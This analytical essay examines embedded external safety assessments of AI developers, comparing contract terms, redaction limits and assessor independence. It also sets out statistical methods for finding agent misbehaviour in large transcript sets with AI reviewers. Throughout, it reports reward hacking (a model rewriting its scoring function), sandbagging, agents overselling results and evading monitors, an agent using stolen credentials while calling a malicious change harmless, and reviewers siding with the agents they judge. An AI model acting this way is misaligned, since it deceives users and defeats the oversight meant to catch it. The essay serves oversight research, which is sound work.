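Anthropic reached the first agreement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is to attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, run alignment assessments and test safeguards. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its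 own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and holding early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models as they run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

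### What the terms allow

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those Apollo and Transluce accepted at OpenAI. The Transluce column is based on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which is unusually specific.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
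| Payment and resources | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the assessor can see | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from training and testing |
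| Questions | METR's own risk assessments | Four claims about whether models subvert control | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Redaction right | Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
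| Veto or other bar on publication | No veto | No finding that rests only on staff conversations, unless OpenAI attests to it | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | In METR's November assessment, whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

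METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those for its October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote while Anthropic could still veto publication. But a company can remove a great deal without a veto, as when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November study of research acceleration.

The bar on publishing results about internal models seriously limits what Transluce can tell the public. Agents in internal use often run on unreleased models, and Transluce will have access to at least one of these. If it finds that the model deceives people, it can tell OpenAI but not customers, journalists or legislators. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is outside OpenAI's management but still part of its governance. Transluce can also take disputes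 about access or redactions to the committee.

Transluce has committed to publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Other assessors could easily do the same, and it would have been useful in earlier reviews. For example, a reader who learns that an assessor asked for July's monitoring logs and did not get them knows which part of the report to trust least.

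### Findings from conversations with staff

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if Apollo establishes it independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, a statement for which the company is answerable. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish the finding if there was one. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the story, correct it or decline. If it declined, readers might learn only that it had refused to attest to something.

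Such a rule makes sense because employees can be wrong about events outside their own team. METR's first review of an Anthropic report showed that even a company's official answers can be wrong because colleagues misunderstood each other. A request for a formal statement makes somebody check the facts, and the company has more to lose by lying in that statement than in a casual remark to a visitor.

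The rule works worst when an outsider most needs it, which is when an employee's word is the only evidence. If the company refuses to answer, that is probably mild evidence that the employee's story is true, since a company that could truthfully deny a damaging claim would usually want to. But it might also refuse because the answer would reveal a trade secret. Many readers will also infer too little from the silence, as the players did in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game.

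When assessors ask for an attestation, OpenAI also learns roughly what an employee said, and sometimes who must have said it. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. Assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. An employee with bad news may still prefer to say nothing, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

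### What the assessors plan to check

In October 2026 METR proposed a form of alignment assessment that would test a developer's self-report. METR would first survey the misbehaviour the company had already recorded in training, testing and internal use, then test whether that record understates the risk. It asks for transcripts, model checkpoints and computing capacity so that it can search for further cases and run experiments on the models.

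In a hypothetical example, a company records 40 cases of misaligned behaviour in 1,000,000 runs. METR searches a random 20,000 of those runs with its own methods and finds 6 cases. That suggests about 300 cases in total, of which the company would have recorded only about 13%. Because 6 is a small number, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 650, but even 110 is nearly three times what the company recorded. If METR's search also missed some cases, the total would be higher still.

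Checkpoints would let METR do more than read the stored transcripts. It could rerun a situation in which an earlier version of the model had behaved well, but under different conditions, for instance with a harder task or less obvious monitoring. The Hugging Face investigators could not do this with the main model.

OpenAI's plan for METR is narrower than METR's proposal. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it intends METR to assess misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.) METR would set its own priorities within that run, sample checkpoints and transcripts from training and tests, and see the run's monitoring records. This access would let METR carry out both stages for one training run,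 but it does not cover agents at work inside the company. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a separate METR assessment of its monitors.

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closer to internal use. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests, and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
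- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as attempts by models to undermine the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. The third claim is essentially a self-report that no cases of subversion occurred. A single clear case would refute it, but confirming it requires complete records and a good search. It also depends on the fourth claim, because finding no attempts means little if the monitors could not have recognised one.

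The idea of building an assessment around explicit claims comes from Apollo Research, whose *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. This partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. However, a list of claims also determines what the assessors will look for. An agent that carelessly deletes other people's files has misbehaved without subverting anything, so Apollo could confirm all four claims at a company whose agents do this kind of damage every week.

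Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its incident record, to find out how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The examination is useful because, as Cotra points out, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment tests.

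Goodfire's role is mostly to help OpenAI understand and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Better debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to verify what OpenAI publishes.

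Results may be hard to compare because there are so many assessors and methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, raised this problem in October, EconoTimes reports. She also warned that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which determines what tools an agent has and how it uses them. METR is better placed than most to compare results because it has agreements with both companies.

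By early December 2026, none of the embedded assessors appeared to have published findings about agents' misbehaviour. METR had deep access at Anthropic for its November study, but the study was about how much AI speeds up research. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January at the earliest. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will run until about mid-March.

### Who pays the assessor

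Anthropic's agreement with Accenture has the same weakness as the old audits in Gujarat, where each plant paid its own auditor. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A damning report could therefore lose Accenture a valuable contract and cast doubt on a product it uses widely in its own business.

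Anthropic concedes much of this. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. That is a fair reason not to wait, but it does not explain why the first embedded assessor had to be such a large customer. Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be less dependent on Anthropic than it first seems, since a large consulting firm with many clients could survive losing one more easily than a small nonprofit could.

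Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason to be lenient. Wanting to be invited back could still make it lenient, because it relies on OpenAI for access, computing and a place to work, and probably hopes for the broader assessment that the two have agreed to attempt in early 2027.

A pooled fund would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat trial if companies could not choose which assessor it paid for. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to suggest, by 15 December 2026, how governments might pay for embedded assessors, secure their access and protect their independence. Until then, Anthropic could at least have a second team recheck Accenture's work.

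### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Altman promised employee-like access, but several of the people closest to the programme say OpenAI has not provided it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of the programme as a whole and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

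Von Arx complains that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. The Hugging Face case suggests that access to these messages matters. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board weeks before the attack, and those on call had advised that a test need not stop. An assessor who sees only models and transcripts could establish what the agents did, but would probably learn little about what the staff knew and why they carried on.

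OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims. This may be true for a narrow technical claim, but it does not address the complaint about the pledge, which concerned employee-like access in general. OpenAI could also have offered more access without an industry standard.

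By early December, Apollo had said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

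The disagreement may partly concern timing, because Apollo's assessment has two stages and its first report is to cover training incentives. But OpenAI promised access to several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour even in the first stage. If Meinke is right, OpenAI is providing considerably less than it promised. Records from part of one model's training could help test Apollo's first claim for that model, but they could not show whether other models had attempted subversion during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

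The public knows about this dispute because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo considers that right essential to the pilot. Without it, Apollo might have had to choose between publishing a thin report with no explanation and leaving without giving a reason.

### Whether residence makes assessors sympathetic

Assessors who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to like the staff and see problems as they do. The assessors' work is also more pleasant if the staff like them. Some METR staff already had personal ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

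Companies can limit these ties, and OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts. Short assignments also help, but an assessor who leaves after six weeks may only just have learned where the important records are. Keeping the same organisation but rotating its staff would preserve more of that knowledge. Publishing enough of the evidence would also help others notice when assessors had been too generous, although redactions limit how much assessors can publish.

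Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff. Anthropic's widened search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, or some 80 million for each of the six METR employees in its offices. These employees will have to use AI models for nearly all the reading and choose carefully which records to examine more closely.

Both Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded assessors with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank cannot expel examiners whose findings it dislikes. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Expelling METR after a critical report would damage Anthropic's reputation, especially now that it has promised access so publicly. It would be much easier for Anthropic to slow its answers to requests or narrow its interpretation of the agreed scope, and outsiders would find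 out only if METR was free to tell them.

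## Experiments on finding misbehaviour in large volumes of logs

An assessor who has obtained a company's transcripts still has to find the misbehaviour in them. At 10 minutes per transcript, one full-time reader would need about 90 years to read a million, and many transcripts would take far longer than 10 minutes.

Assessors therefore leave most of the reading to AI models, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute at first and 400 million by the last visit. This speed helps only if the AI reviewers catch most of the misbehaviour without flagging too many harmless transcripts, and researchers have begun to measure both.

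### A test with known answers

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers need transcripts whose contents they already know. METR (2025) published such a collection, called MALT, from runs in which leading models worked on METR's own test tasks. People read a subset of the runs and labelled the misbehaviour they found, including reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. METR then had AI models score how suspicious the runs looked. The best of them scored a random case of reward hacking above a random harmless run 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%.

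Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test with five AI reviewers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano were used in METR's test, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were newer. They paid particular attention to false alarms and added a second set of transcripts from agents working for real users.

To compare the reviewers, Hall and Thompson set each one's alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. At that false-alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging in METR's transcripts.

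In one easy case, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and said so in its chain of thought. All the reviewers recognised this as reward hacking, but they missed some less obvious cases.

The sandbagging result is weaker evidence about real use because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that underperformed without being told to might leave different traces. The human labels may also contain mistakes, and if a reviewer spots a case the labellers missed, it counts as a false alarm.

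Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to review. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that ratio applies to a false-alarm rate of 5%, roughly one transcript in 25 or 30 contained misbehaviour. A company whose agents misbehave less often would get far more false alarms per real catch.

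Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate is possible because an assessor who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 7.8% of transcripts. The true rate of misbehaviour is (7.8 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5), or about 3%. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the true rate is only about 2%. That error is tolerable when misbehaviour is common. But if only one run in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, an error of just 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate is ten times the rate the assessor wants to measure.

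### Misbehaviour in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI reviewers for this kind of estimate. Transluce took about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from its own work, and looked for two behaviours. The first was overselling success, where an agent makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about its work, for instance by claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. The second was monitor evasion, where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission.

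Transluce counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written instructions. While developing the instructions, the researchers checked verdicts on 100 random sessions and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every verdict of "severe". These checks are better at catching false alarms than missed cases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

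The difference between the two columns suggests that one group's rate shouldn't be applied to another. Transluce's staff may have given their agents different tasks, used different models or supervised them more closely. A rate of 2% among SWE-chat users is therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Zhang also cautions against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

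### How false alarms swamp reviewers

The next table shows the results we would expect if an AI reviewer read a million transcripts with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These rates are close to what the best reviewers achieved on sandbagging.

| Runs with misbehaviour | Real cases | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 1 in 4 |
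| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1 in 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 49,995 | 1 in 626 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.8 on average | 50,000 | 1 in 62,500 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly all the transcripts in every row are harmless. If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, 50,000 flags would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. In the last row, this work would turn up at most one real case, and a reviewer who had dismissed tens of thousands of consecutive flags could easily dismiss that one too.

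Even a much better reviewer, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would still raise 1,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. If one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one harmless transcript in 12,500, for half of the reviewer's flags to be real.

As agents misbehave less often, an assessor will have to go through more false alarms to find each real case. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

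### What a clean sample can show

An assessor who cannot search everything can search a random sample. Suppose a fraction r of all runs contains misbehaviour. The chance that a single random transcript is harmless is 1 − r, so the chance that n random transcripts are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is about e^(−rn). It falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If the assessor finds no cases, the true rate is therefore, with 95% confidence,

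r < 3 ÷ n

If the reviewer's sensitivity is s, the assessor finds cases at a rate of only r × s, and the limit becomes

r < 3 ÷ (n × s)

The table shows how many random transcripts an assessor would have to search, without finding a case, to support a claim that misbehaviour is rarer than a given rate.

| Claimed upper limit | Perfect reviewer | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
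| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,750,000 | 6,000,000 |

Smaller samples provide almost no evidence about a rate of one in a million. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have only a 1% chance of containing a case at that rate, so the assessor would almost certainly find nothing whether the developer's claim was true or false. Transluce reported a rate of 0.0% for monitor evasion, but even if that means no cases at all in 3,671 sessions, the true rate for similar sessions could still be about one in 1,200.

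For a given sensitivity, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many transcripts the company has. If no misbehaviour is found in a sample of 3 million transcripts, the limit is about one in a million whether the company has 20 million transcripts or 500 million. At that rate, a company with 20 million transcripts could have 20 undiscovered cases, and one with 500 million could have 500.

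Someone also has to check every flag before declaring a sample clean. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a sample of 3 million transcripts would produce about 150,000 false flags. The sensitivity in the formula therefore also has to account for real misbehaviour that is flagged but that the reviewer misses.

Random sampling is much better at finding misbehaviour that involves many agents than misbehaviour by one. In the Hugging Face incident, a random 0.1% of OpenAI's transcripts would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and a random 1% would almost certainly have included one. If a single agent had misused a password once, the 1% sample would have had a 99% chance of missing it.

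### Why the assessor should draw the sample

These formulas hold only if every transcript has the same chance of selection. If the developer chooses the transcripts, a sample may contain no misbehaviour because of how it was chosen.

This can happen even if the developer is honest. Suppose a developer has a million runs containing 100 cases of misbehaviour, and 60 of the cases occurred in security tests, which make up 5% of the runs. A random sample of 30,000 from all the runs would contain three cases on average and would have a 5% chance of containing none. If the developer left out the security tests because a different team stores them, the chance of finding none would rise to about 28%. A dishonest developer could also remove every transcript its own monitor had flagged.

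In a better procedure, the developer first fixes a numbered list of all its transcripts. The assessor then draws random numbers and asks for those transcripts. If the developer can't produce some of them, the assessor should report how many are missing rather than accept replacements, because the missing transcripts may be the ones that show misbehaviour. Proving that the list itself is complete requires other evidence.

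The timing of the draw also matters. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses economic theory and finds that even rare random audits can deter every type of agent that can hide misconduct, if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and nobody can learn in advance which runs the auditor will pick. Similarly, if a company's staff know that an assessor will examine the first week of March, they can watch their agents more carefully that week.

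Gans and Holden also found that stronger auditing leads undeterred agents to hide their violations better. So an assessor who finds fewer cases after running more audits can't be sure that the agents have improved.

### AI reviewers that judge related models

The AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the reviewers often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

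In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as harmless. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer, which METR asked to look at the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, on the grounds that the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the agent might have believed the repository's owner had too.

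The reviewers also made mistakes unrelated to leniency. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR saw no sign that any reviewer had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

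We can't tell from METR's experience whether the reviewers were lenient because they were judging closely related models. A transcript presents events from the agent's point of view, so a model from another developer might have been just as lenient after reading millions of tokens of the agent's reasoning. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models favour others from the same company, but their October results concern accuracy in general.

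The answer also affects how far outsiders can trust a developer's own figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. It proposes that outside assessors test whether the monitors can be trusted, whether they cover all internal use, and whether they would detect a rogue deployment.

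### Ways to improve the search

Using reviewer models from a different developer is the obvious precaution against favouritism, but it can fail for practical reasons. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have helped, but they kept METR's wording to make the results comparable. A developer may also refuse to let a competitor's model read transcripts from its unreleased systems. An assessor could instead run an open model on the developer's own machines, but open models have tended to miss more misbehaviour. Models from different companies may also miss the same misbehaviour, since they learn from much of the same text.

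Two reviewers can also read the same transcripts. The benefit depends on whether one flag is enough to raise an alarm or both reviewers must flag the transcript. The figures below assume a million runs with 100 cases, and reviewers who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Rule | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | About 50,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 64 | About 2,500 |
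| Two reviewers, either may flag | 96 | About 97,500 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree makes the workload manageable but misses another 16 cases. The figures also hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, double review changes nothing, and two copies of one model will probably make nearly the same mistakes.

AISI's *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing agents' test runs, recommends that people inspect the passages behind an AI reviewer's verdict, because the verdict may be wrong or misleading. This is sound advice, but METR found its spot checks difficult because short passages made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. Such checks also catch mistakes only in what the AI reviewer reported.

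To estimate how much a reviewer misses, an assessor can plant synthetic attacks among the real transcripts. Neither the AI reviewer nor the people who check its flags should know which transcripts are synthetic. If they find 40 of 50 planted cases, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 66% to 90%. A cautious assessor would use 66% in the formula. Finding no misbehaviour in a sample of 3 million transcripts would then support an upper limit of about 1.5 cases per million.

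AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of synthetic attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. For a clean sample of 3 million, that range would move the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour only from about 1 to 1.3 per million. Misbehaviour of a kind that nobody thought to plant is a greater danger, because the reviewer's sensitivity to it may be close to zero. A clean sample would then be almost no evidence of how common it is.

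An assessor should plant harmless transcripts too, especially ones that look suspicious at first, because testing a reviewer only on transcripts that contain misbehaviour could lead the assessor to choose one that flags everything. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. With the first reward schemes, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false alarms low.

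If assessors know where misbehaviour is likely, they can find more of it on a limited budget by searching there. Suppose a million runs contain 10 cases of misbehaviour, and 8 of them are among the 20,000 runs in which agents had access to sensitive systems. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts from all the runs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A sample of the same size from the 20,000 sensitive runs would have a more than 99% chance.

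But a targeted search provides no evidence about the other 980,000 runs, and it relies on someone's idea of where to look. An assessor could therefore use part of the budget to check the sensitive runs and part to check a random sample of the rest. The assessor could then publish a separate result for each group, because the result for one would not show how agents behaved in the other.

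## Confidentiality objections and what redaction removes

An assessor who has found misbehaviour in a company's transcripts still needs the company's permission to tell anyone. Developers have reasons, some of them good, to keep transcripts, training records and monitoring details confidential. They may object to letting an assessor see this material or to making it public. Concerns about privacy, lawsuits and leaks are to some extent reasons to limit both. Protecting trade secrets and monitoring details is mostly a reason not to publish, because an assessor who keeps them confidential doesn't help a competitor or an attacker.

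### Trade secrets

Training records show which tasks a model practised on, how much computing power each kind of training used, and which experiments failed. A competitor with those records could skip months of expensive trial and error. A competitor could also train its own model to imitate raw chains of thought. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, because published evidence may increase the danger it describes if it helps every developer, including the careless ones, move faster.

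Confidentiality concerns are weak reasons to refuse assessors access. METR doesn't sell AI models, and Anthropic has shared data on training and on unreleased models with METR's staff. An assessor who works with several developers could accidentally carry ideas from one to another, but can reduce that risk by keeping the projects separate.

Whether confidentiality objections justify withholding evidence depends on what the evidence is. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from the number of runs a monitor examined, the share of synthetic attacks it caught or the number of confirmed cases. Developers have also allowed short passages of reasoning to be published, such as the 30 in the Hugging Face report that OpenAI approved. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: some longer extracts of reasoning, details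 of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report. These removals did not affect the evaluation's conclusions.

The causes of misbehaviour are harder to publish. If a model learned to cheat because training rewarded it, the proof is in the records that competitors would most like to see. But some help to competitors is desirable. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read other companies' papers and risk reports to learn how those companies handle alignment training and monitoring, and that more detail would make these documents more useful to them.

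### Private data in transcripts

People type medical questions, unpublished code and passwords into AI systems, and an employee's agent may read colleagues' emails. Users may accept the developer's staff seeing a flagged conversation but object to an outside organisation seeing it. This is a reason to limit the assessor's access even if it publishes nothing. Removing names may not solve the problem, because the details of a coding session can reveal which company it came from.

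Test and training records raise the fewest privacy problems because the agents mostly work on invented tasks. These records can still contain outsiders' data, as when Claude reached another organisation's production database during a security test. When a developer uses agents internally, much of the data belongs to the developer and its employees, whom it can inform in advance.

Customers' transcripts need the most protection. An AI reviewer could read them on the developer's machines and show people only the flagged passages, with each name or password replaced by a consistent label. Without consistent labels, an assessor might not notice that an agent had used the same employee's password twice. Secure enclaves might let a program count cases in records that no outsider reads. Counts and paraphrases are then usually enough for the published report.

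### Details of monitoring

Anyone who knows exactly what a monitor looks for can try to evade it. That includes future models, because developers train them on internet text, which may include published descriptions of monitors. An assessor needs these details to test a monitor properly, so the risk of evasion is a reason to limit the assessor's access only if the assessor might leak them.

Assessors can usually publish how well a monitor works without explaining how to defeat it. METR announced in March and October 2026 that tests had found gaps in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers can ask the companies about such statements, which contain very little that would help an attacker.

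GovAI wants companies to publish a monitoring coverage figure for each type of deployment, but these figures could show attackers where nobody is watching. A developer could close a gap first and then publish the old figure and the date of the repair, much as security researchers give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it. Keeping the gap secret permanently would leave other developers unaware of a weakness that their own monitors may share.

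### Lawsuits and share prices

Even a wrong finding can do damage. Suppose an assessor writes in a draft that an agent copied a customer's data, and a later search shows that it didn't. The customer's lawyers may still obtain the draft, and a news story about it could lower the company's share price. Managers who expect this may commission fewer investigations and put less in writing, so demanding openness could leave everyone knowing less. The objection applies to access as well as publication, because a court can order a company to hand over unpublished documents.

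But if the harm is real, liability is no reason to hide it. The customer needs the finding to claim compensation, and investors who don't know about it may pay too much for shares. The risk of error is a reason to let the developer correct facts in a draft, as companies could before METR published the Frontier Risk Report. Legislators can also make investigations less risky for a company. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil damages suits, although lawyers can use facts its investigators collect.

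Assessors could also profit from knowing a finding early. METR warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge of the subject.

### Leaks and METR's confidentiality rules

Every extra person who knows a secret might reveal it by mistake or sell it. An assessor that works with several developers is also an attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed, but they failed. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, and it has since invested more in security.

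A few careful assessors may add little to the risk of a leak that a company already accepts. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 200 employees know it, the chance of a leak is about 18.1%, and six assessors raise it to 18.6%. If only 10 employees know it, the same six assessors raise the chance from 1.0% to 1.6%. A developer therefore has a better case for withholding a closely guarded training method than for withholding transcripts that hundreds of its engineers can open. It can also have assessors work on its own computers, as embedded assessors often do, so that the records never leave its premises.

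METR described its precautions in February 2026, before both near-misses. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do or which developer made it, and they refer to the model by an animal code name. METR runs background checks on the people it hires and trains them with mock questioning. It keeps a log of slips and near-misses, limits which transcripts each researcher can open, and tests or audits its security at least once a year.

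The same rules can keep useful information from the public. METR tells its staff to base comments about developers only on public information, and warns that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information. An employee who followed this advice could not mention at a conference that a developer had refused to share its transcripts. The public would learn of the refusal only if METR put it in an official report, and METR may need the developer's agreement to do that.

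### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic shows how much information readers can lose even when an assessor sees a great deal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

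METR could freely publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further, so readers have METR's judgement on that question without the analysis behind it.

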